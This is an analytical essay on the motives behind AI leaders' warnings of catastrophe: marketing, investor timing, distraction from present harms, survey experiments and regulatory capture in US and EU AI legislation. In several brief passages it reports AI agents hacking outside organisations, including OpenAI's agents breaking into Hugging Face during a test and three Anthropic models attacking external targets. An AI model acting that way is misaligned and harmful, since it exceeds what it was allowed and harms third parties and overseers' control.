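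AI is closer to the television films in this respect. Subscribing to Claude doesn't noticeably raise someone's own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, so he can fear the technology and use it anyway. Otherwise the comparison is poor. The students were supposedly reacting against advice from an authority, whereas Seymour and Serazio think the audience takes danger as evidence of power. The Surgeon General also wasn't selling the films, whereas AI leaders sell the technology they warn about. And anyone can try a chatbot in a minute, so he should learn more about its usefulness from using it than from a warning, much as the Dutch pupils learned more from the covers than from the symbols. The experiments make it plausible that a warning need not put customers off, but they don't show that it would persuade them to buy AI.

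### Investors and the timing of share listings

Investors can't try next year's model, so they have more reason to listen to warnings about it. Ng said it was ridiculous for any business to claim that its product could wipe out humanity, but that doing so "turns out to be an effective tactic" for convincing investors of the product's power. His own businesses teach people to use AI, so he benefits if the public isn't afraid of it.

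An Associated Press analysis, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), linked the September warnings to the American midterm elections and to Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public while investors were nervous. According to the analysis, both companies used Coxon's resignation post to advertise their safety work and to look like cautious market leaders when they needed new capital. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, also told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market debuts.

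The timing of Amodei's essay fits this view, since he published it less than ten weeks before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI fits the view badly, because Altman endorsed the essay on the same day that he ruled out a listing in 2026. Unlisted companies need investors too, but OpenAI would not be selling shares to the public that year. A more ordinary explanation for the timing is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. In their defense, Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

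Amodei's public statements are a problem for the investor theory. His estimates of the danger became milder in the year before the listing, whereas an executive who thought talk of danger raised his company's share price would have made his estimates more severe.

It is easier to see why the warnings didn't drive investors away. Investors can't protect themselves from extinction by buying something else. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, shares in a supermarket chain carry that risk as much as shares in Anthropic do. Anthropic may even be the better investment because of the power that supposedly comes with the danger. Lawsuits, or a law that delays the next model, would affect only the AI company and ought to lower its share price. By this reasoning, a chief executive risks little investor support by talking about extinction but considerably more by asking for binding limits, so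 asking for limits is better evidence of sincerity.

It is unclear whether warnings attract investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. They found no evidence that the warnings caused this growth, and thought it simpler to assume that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. That seems right, since investors could see a working product. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, became the most valuable company in the world under a chief executive, Jensen Huang, who calls such warnings "cheap" and "made up". A proper test would compare similar companies whose leaders do and don't warn about AI, but there are only a few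 leading AI companies and they differ in too many other ways.

### Whether distant dangers hide present ones

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the industry is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than its data centres' environmental effects, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or the use of AI in war, where "these systems are already used to kill people". Hacking, surveillance and war are weaker examples, because Amodei based his case for a slowdown largely on the hacking, and Anthropic had quarrelled publicly with the Defense Department over surveillance and weapons. The environmental effects support her argument better, because none of the leaders included them among the dangers he named in September.

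The linguist Emily Bender has made this argument for years, including in a 2023 *Scientific American* article with the sociologist Alex Hanna, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". She has also explained rich people's interest in extinction by saying that AI would probably hurt the elite only after it had hurt everybody else, a remark quoted in *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). An algorithm that wrongly denies people loans or parole, for example, will rarely hurt a technology executive. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, took a similar line and called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive.

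Swoboda and colleagues rewrote this argument, as it usually appears in the press, with its premises spelled out. It begins with four effects that talk of existential risk is supposed to have:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while asking to regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on future AI.

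The next premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from harms that AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. On investment, they answered that ChatGPT is a better explanation than such talk, and that more money could pay for work on both present harms and existential risk.

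They accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, but did so by playing down the risks. Money and power are therefore enough to explain why people listen to executives.

Swoboda and colleagues give weaker evidence that companies don't steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model were "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that the company's agreements with employees stopped them from reporting safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI preferred silence about every kind of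 harm. But a company can respond to a scandal, or try to silence its staff, and still prefer to talk about the distant future in interviews.

The best evidence against the argument comes from legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, a present danger, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

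Even if all four effects existed, people might still pay attention to both kinds of harm. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs (for example, removing prejudice from a model's training data may do nothing to prevent extinction), but they judge the argument as a whole "largely unsupported". They have a stake in the question, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. They also rely partly on signs that concern about present harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

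### The survey experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick a flattering result afterwards. They divided participants into four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks, one about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Each of the first three groups read five headlines with short introductions. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ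 only in content.

Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms or, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the many tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

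| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
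| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second experiment fell, and that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about immediate harm. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

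Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have set out to defend people who warn about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes's social media post announcing the result, which referred to "sci-fi doom", and says that any bias she had was in the other direction.

The treatment was weak, though. Five headlines shifted people's view of existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the change on the ten-point scale could have been due to chance. Such a small shift could hardly have displaced other worries. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time and must choose between topics. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't vary who gave the warning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that their result counts against a simple distraction effect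 on individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The result makes Shoker and Bender's argument somewhat less plausible but doesn't test it directly, because they are talking mostly about journalists, funders and governments.

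### Trust, recruits and blame

Leaders who admit that their product is dangerous may seem more honest than those who deny it. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that people want to know that companies are developing AI safely, and that this starts with what the companies do themselves. AI companies would benefit from the goodwill because AI is, in Serazio's words, "deeply unpopular".

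AI company heads may find it easier to be frank about extinction than about other dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction has not led the public to lasting action, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, a conclusion the researchers checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. A company head who wanted credit for frankness without angering the public would therefore do better to discuss extinction and not jobs. Altman came closer to this than Amodei in September, when he left unemployment off his list of the two ways AI could go very badly. Amodei has been warning about entry-level office jobs since May 2025, which is unlikely to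 make him popular with office workers.

Warnings may also help with hiring. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of existential risk makes work at an AI company sound important and prestigious, but they cite nothing to support this. Amodei's own account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety practices is better support. But people who join because they take the danger seriously may later act on that belief. Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, and hundreds of his colleagues had already signed the July letter. The company endorsed that letter, but recruiting with insincere warnings is risky because staff like these would be quick to embarrass a management that didn't mean what it said.

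Ng also suspects that companies are preparing an excuse, and he warned that they have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". He said that people should hold those who run an AI system responsible for what it does, just as they would blame the person who dents a wall with a hammer and not the hammer. Describing AI agents as escaping or rebelling does make it easier to forget that engineers at OpenAI set up the test from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. Ng still credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously since then.

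It is doubtful that warnings would protect a company in court. American cigarette makers argued for decades that smokers knew the danger and chose to smoke anyway. An AI company might argue the same about a customer who used an agent after reading about the risks, but Hugging Face had not chosen to accept the risks of OpenAI's agents. A public warning could even help a bystander who sues, because it shows that the company foresaw the harm.

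### Whether anyone would choose to sell this way

The most common reply to all these theories is that companies don't normally attract customers by saying that their product may kill them. Arms makers boast of how deadly their weapons are, but their buyers expect to use them against other people. Firms that sell burglar alarms frighten people about burglars, and AI leaders do something similar when they warn about reckless competitors or authoritarian states. The comparison doesn't fit Anthropic's announcement that three of its own models had hacked into outside organisations.

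A company that wanted only publicity could have chosen a safer message, because warnings about AI also invite bans. Swoboda and colleagues call such warnings a risky way for a company to distract people, because they would probably make voters and politicians more worried about AI and lead to more regulation now. Most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 supported a conditional ban on superintelligence.

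The risk was smaller in Washington in 2026, however. Donald Trump called the danger to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of advisers on science and technology, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Amodei and Altman lost some favour with the administration by contradicting it. But because Trump was so reluctant to regulate AI, they could also ask for limits with little risk that the government would impose them soon.

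## The view that warnings are meant to win favourable regulation

AI leaders who ask for limits on their own companies may expect to profit from those limits. On this view, a leader tells the public that AI could kill everyone, frightened politicians pass a law, and the law hurts competitors more than it hurts the leader's own company. Economists call the result *regulatory capture*, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public. The theory is much older than the AI companies, and we can compare its predictions with what the companies have done about actual bills.

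### How an industry can profit from its own regulation

The American economist George Stigler set out the theory in 1971. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities. Congress created the board in 1938, and in over thirty years it had not let in any new major carriers. Passengers paid higher fares as a result.

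Airlines often win such fights, even though passengers greatly outnumber them, because each airline has far more at stake than each passenger. Suppose a rule adds $2 a year to the bills of 100 million customers and passes the resulting $200 million to one company. The company will spend a few million on lobbyists to keep the rule, but no customer will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $2. Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most laws written for particular technologies, adds that officials know less about a new technology than the firms that make it. They have to ask those firms for advice, and the firms tend to recommend rules that they can easily meet.

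Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added the part about morality in 1983. His example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the laws on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists in his speeches. This could work even if the two groups never met and the Baptists were sincere.

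The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. It calls many of the campaigners "undoubtedly sincere" and accepts that people in the industry may share their concerns. It argues that sincerity changes little, because a rule that burdens small firms does so whatever its supporters' motives. One person can also fit both roles. Amodei could fear AI and still benefit from a law regulating it, so proof that he gains from a law would not show that he warned in order to get it.

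One can sometimes learn more from a rule's details than from who supports it. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the eastern United States, where the coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have satisfied the environmentalists but not the mining interests. One can likewise check an AI bill for provisions that help the big companies without making anyone safer.

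Dickinson's own example from the technology industry is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot measure on privacy, and lawmakers hurried to pass a milder law before voters could approve it. Dickinson writes that lobbyists supplied some of the language and that the industry tried to shape the bill rather than kill it. The law had vague definitions and convenient exceptions, and large firms could bear its costs more easily than small ones. He concedes that the law also gave people new rights and that nobody necessarily acted in bad faith. In this case, one law served two aims by giving the companies both weaker rules and an advantage over small competitors.

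### What a fixed cost does to firms of different sizes

A hypothetical example illustrates the economic mechanism. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to carry out tests, write reports and employ safety staff, which costs each firm $20 million a year regardless of its size. The table shows what share of a firm's revenue this takes, with and without an exemption for firms that earn less than $500 million a year.

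| Firm's yearly revenue | Share without the exemption | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 million | 40% | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the law would probably put the smallest firm out of business. The exemption prevents this, but the $600 million challenger still pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the market leader does. A revenue threshold therefore protects start-ups better than it protects the firms most likely to overtake the leader.

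The leader can even profit from the law. If it makes 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it recovers its $20 million once the law lets it take about $67 million in sales from rivals, equal to about a ninth of the challenger's revenue. A leader that foresaw this might support the law without caring about safety.

The example leaves out the cost of making a frontier model. If one training run costs $1 billion, the law adds 2%, and investors who will provide $1 billion will probably provide $1.02 billion. A reporting duty is therefore a minor obstacle compared with the price of chips. A licence is a more serious one because the licensing agency can refuse it or take a year to decide. Models go out of date within months, so a year's delay could ruin even a well-funded newcomer. The accusation that AI companies want regulation to keep competitors out is therefore stronger when they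 ask for licences than when they ask for reporting duties.

### The accusers and Altman's request for licences

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. OpenAI was then well ahead of nearly everyone else, so people who think the warnings are meant to keep out competitors have cited this testimony ever since.

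The investor Marc Andreessen made the accusation famous three weeks later. *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) has a section on the Baptists and bootleggers of AI. Fudzilla (2023) quotes his claim that large companies would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that he expanded on the comparison on a podcast sponsored by his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, using the example of Prohibition in the 1920s, when devout Christians wanted alcohol banned and gangsters stood to get rich by selling it illegally. Andreessen accepts that some people who warn about AI are sincere, but he argues that they provide cover for those who aren't.

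Andreessen has his own commercial interest, since his firm invests in young AI companies, which would benefit from fewer rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, question the sincerity of businesses that complain of capture when it suits them, and cite Andreessen as an example. Yandle's theory also applies to opposition to regulation, because people who sincerely believe in free enterprise can act as the Baptists for an investor who wants no safety rules.

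Sacks, also a venture capitalist, made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025, when he was Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law Anthropic had just supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer for small firms. It doesn't cover a challenger with revenue of $600 million, but very few AI developers were that size in 2025.

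The philosopher Thomas Metcalf raised this worry in a 2025 academic article, *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*. According to Dickinson, Metcalf thinks AI is especially open to capture because it changes fast, the companies know much more about it than the regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions exist, and they make capture more likely if a regulator is set up, but they don't show whether anyone issued warnings in order to get one.

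The R Street Institute suggests that AI companies have a reason to want protection because their market is competitive. It points out that the lead in AI has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that prices have fallen by around 80% since 2023 after adjusting for quality. Companies may also help write a law because they expect a harsher one if they stay away. That was a reasonable fear, since there were more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures within a year.

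Altman had an answer to Andreessen in 2023. He recommended licences but said he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). A week after his testimony, OpenAI proposed an international body for superintelligence and wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licences or audits. The proposal would have exempted most of Andreessen's start-ups, but a company about to catch up with OpenAI would still have needed permission, and the agency would probably have turned to OpenAI for technical advice.

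OpenAI's lobbying in Europe at about the same time is a better reason to doubt Altman. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken its planned AI Act. In a 2022 paper for officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. Altman was thus asking Washington for strict rules before any bill existed there, while his company was resisting the strict rules already proposed in Brussels. If he had wanted regulation to keep out competitors, he would have had little reason to resist the European rules, which OpenAI could afford more easily than a start-up could. It seems more likely that he wanted to appear responsible, or that he favoured rules on future systems but not on the one he was selling.

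OpenAI did once ask the government to act directly against a competitor. In a March 2025 letter to the White House, which Dickinson cites, it described the Chinese company DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended a ban on its models. DeepSeek had caused a stock market panic that January with a cheap open-weight model. But OpenAI based its request on the danger of Chinese influence and did not need to mention extinction.

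### What the companies did about actual bills

If the leaders warn to get strict laws that hurt their rivals, one would expect their companies to support strict laws. The companies have done so only occasionally.

In Europe, most of the industry worked to weaken the AI Act. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies tried to widen the exemption for open-source models, raise the computing-power threshold for the strictest duties, and shift duties from the builders of general-purpose models to their users. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was an early shareholder in the French company Mistral and an adviser to it. He lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models instead of binding rules. The final law kept binding rules but made them lighter for many open models.

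The European Union then published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) complain in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts became weaker until the protection of human rights was optional, but loss of control stayed among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. This gives some support to the view that talk of catastrophe pushes present harms aside in regulation, an effect the experiments with headlines could not test. However, independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code. Bengio has no AI company to protect, so the result could reflect his worries as much as the companies' wishes.

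California came closest to passing the kind of law that incumbents should want if capture theory is right. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued if a model caused mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for major changes, including dropping a new state agency and penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After the bill's sponsor made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk said it was a tough call but supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it.

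Anthropic's request to drop the agency fits the theory poorly. In Stigler's account, industries capture the agencies that regulate them, so a company hoping for a protected market would have wanted to keep the agency. Anthropic's objections are more easily explained by a dislike of officials who could penalise the company before anything had gone wrong. Musk's position is also hard to explain by profit alone, because the bill would have covered xAI, though it would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

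The table compares the companies' responses to the Californian bill and the European code.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | European code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

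In September 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

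Anthropic had already published a safety policy of the kind SB 53 requires, so it risked little by supporting the bill. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they then spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. This advantage is probably the most plausible commercial motive for Anthropic's support. It would have been small, though, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published safety policies by then.

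In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which resembled SB 53 but had larger fines. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that the fines could endanger smaller companies, an objection he would be unlikely to make if he wanted to drive them out of business. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that the bill didn't apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version but asked for a national standard. The law takes effect in January 2027.

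The Californian argument of early 2026 was about children's use of chatbots, not extinction. OpenAI had proposed a ballot measure that competed with a stricter one from the campaign group Common Sense Media, and in January the two agreed on a joint version. This is fairly close to Dickinson's story about the privacy law, in which an industry that could not stop regulation helped to write it. Companies evidently try to shape rules on ordinary dangers, and don't need to warn of extinction to do so.

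The companies have also disagreed about whether states should make such laws. In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies supported it, but Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that it was far too blunt because it would remove state laws without a national replacement. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them.

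Anthropic has mostly supported moderate laws that would bind it, after working to soften them, while OpenAI opposed or tried to weaken several of the laws that came closest to passing. Hassabis is harder to classify because he doesn't run Google's lobbying, but Google opposed SB 1047 a year after he signed the statement on extinction. Capture in Stigler's original sense fits Anthropic better than the others, but the laws Anthropic supported were too light to keep many competitors out.

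### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending is split the same way, but the sums are larger. Much of the money goes to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch one called Leading the Future, which said it had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Birhane and colleagues describe its purpose as promoting "industry-friendly policies" and presenting the industry in a good light. They list Mark Zuckerberg among its founders, but Meta set up its own super PACs.

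Leading the Future wants a single national framework in place of state laws. It named Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who want safeguards on AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both warn of catastrophe, but Anthropic's money and that of OpenAI's president went to opposite sides of the midterm campaign.

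Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't prove anything about Altman's beliefs. They do make it hard to describe the industry as one group frightening voters to get regulation, since far more of its money went to the side that wanted less. Someone suspicious of Anthropic could reply that $20 million is a cheap way for a company with $20 billion in revenue to buy rules that suit it. But Anthropic was spending against a better-funded opponent and annoying an administration it needed for contracts, which would be a poor way to seek government favours if that were its only aim.

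### Two studies of industry influence

Researchers have also studied influence across the whole industry. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including one group interview, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and foundations in the United States, Britain and the European Union. None worked at a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what AI regulation should achieve, what the industry wanted, and how it tried to get it. They chose interviews because most information about the industry's influence isn't public, and kept them anonymous so that the experts could discuss the policy process in more depth.

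Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than Stigler's followers do. In their definition, an industry captures policy when its influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, so a company that successfully lobbies for a weak law, or for no law, has captured policy too. Most of the experts thought American AI policy had not yet been captured. They mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none.

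Only three of them discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it. One, an executive at an American think tank, said AI developers weren't yet trying to build barriers against competitors because they hadn't yet managed to make money from their products, a reason that no longer applies. The other, an economist, said such barriers don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", as in the 2% example above.

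The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A policy analyst thought some put public safety first. A think-tank leader agreed that some were sincere but thought more selfish companies could exploit their position. Staff at a foundation suggested that a big company may support a rule when its rivals are doing something unpopular, so that it looks better by comparison. Each explanation could be true of different companies, and the interviews don't show how common each one is.

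Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said the industry influences policy by setting the agenda, meaning it decides what officials worry about and which remedies they consider. In 13 interviews they mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and in 10 they mentioned funding academic research. Warnings of catastrophe could be a form of agenda-setting, and one British expert described companies holding workshops for officials on which risks matter most. But most of the arguments the experts had heard were against regulation: that America must beat China, that safety hinders innovation, or that open-source software drives economic growth. One said executives who oppose rules like to claim that the engineers who actually build AI aren't afraid of it, which plays down the danger.

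The study is small, and Wei and colleagues found the experts partly through their own contacts. The interviews also took place before the fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The study still gives a picture of what well-informed people who didn't work at AI companies thought in early 2024, and that picture counts against Andreessen's account. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less keen in private, as *Time* had reported about OpenAI.

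Birhane and colleagues instead studied 100 news articles. Three of the seven researchers, including Birhane, work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The group is severely critical of the AI industry and wants governments to treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They listed 27 ways companies capture regulation, from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers. Two researchers then read each article separately, marked every method they found, and settled their differences by discussion, arriving at 249 instances.

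The researchers also recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify the industry's position. They found such arguments in 49 of the 100 articles and sorted them into 11 recurring narratives. The most common, in 16% of all the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape came second with 15%, followed by appeals to the national interest and then to competitiveness, with 12%. The rest included claims that lawmakers don't understand technology and that companies should regulate themselves. None of the 11 was that AI is so dangerous that governments must regulate it.

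This absence would be surprising if warnings were the industry's main tool for influencing the law. The researchers wrote the arguments down in their own words before grouping them, rather than choosing from a fixed list, so they were free to record one about danger. They were also unlikely to have left it out to help the companies. But their list of methods included hyping a technology and posing as a guardian of safety, which could both cover some warnings. A researcher who had recorded a warning under one of those methods might not have recorded it again as a narrative.

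The percentages need careful reading because the 100 articles came from two sources. The researchers took 25 from a collection that colleagues had shared in a private forum and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 24% of the shared articles and 13% of the Reuters ones. The researchers found lobbying in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. A wire service reports what people do and say in public, so it will miss much private influence.

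The dates of the Reuters articles matter even more here. The articles come from three periods around the international AI summits (October 2023 to February 2024, April to June 2024, and January to March 2025). This leaves out Altman's request for licences, the main fight over SB 1047, and everything after March 2025, including the warnings of 2026. The researchers also searched headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "Google" and "regulation", but not "Anthropic", the company that Sacks accused. The search could easily have missed an article whose headline named only Anthropic.

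The coding was also difficult. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same methods in only 21 of the 100 articles. In 44 they agreed on at least one method but not all, and in 35 on none. These figures cover the 27 methods, and Birhane and colleagues report no such check for the 11 narratives. They also say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The study is fair evidence that the industry's public arguments in those months were usually against regulation, but it provides very little evidence about Anthropic or 2026.

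*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which criticises central regulation, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. It warns that interest groups could capture a national AI regulator, but notes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades and have more often made clever use of existing rules. The groups to worry about would include doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose income AI threatens. If that is right, the groups that seek AI regulation for their own gain may mostly be outside the AI industry.

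### The response in Washington

A bid for favourable federal rules would have gone badly anyway. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. When Altman, Amodei and the others raised the alarm in September 2026, he responded with talk of a hoax. His administration also dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt to shield themselves from competition, repeating Andreessen's argument about them.

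ABC News reported that a small federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some of the companies' models. Biden set it up in 2023, and companies submit their models voluntarily. The arrangement lets companies say that someone outside has checked their work, but it gives no one the power to stop a release.

OpenAI asked for more than this on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, when it called for mandatory national safety rules. The request was consistent with its opposition to SB 1047, which it had based partly on the argument that such rules should be national. OpenAI was also under pressure at the time over the attack on Hugging Face. National rules might free it from state laws if Congress chose to override them, and OpenAI had wanted that since at least March 2025. Later in September, its representatives told reporters that the companies would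 need independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate. By the end of November, Altman and Brockman were proposing limits that the companies would agree on among themselves.

In practice, the companies got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Nvidia signed even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the warnings are made up, so a signature is weak evidence that a leader believes in the danger.

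An accord of this kind can't keep a newcomer out of the market as a licence could, but it may help the companies by letting politicians who don't want a law say that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety techniques and tests in this way, to influence the law as well as to reduce harm. The AI Now Institute similarly complains in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that government interest in existential risk strengthened officials' ties with the industry, since most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. This version of the theory, in which warnings help a company to be seen to act and so to avoid a law, fits OpenAI's record better than Andreessen's version does.

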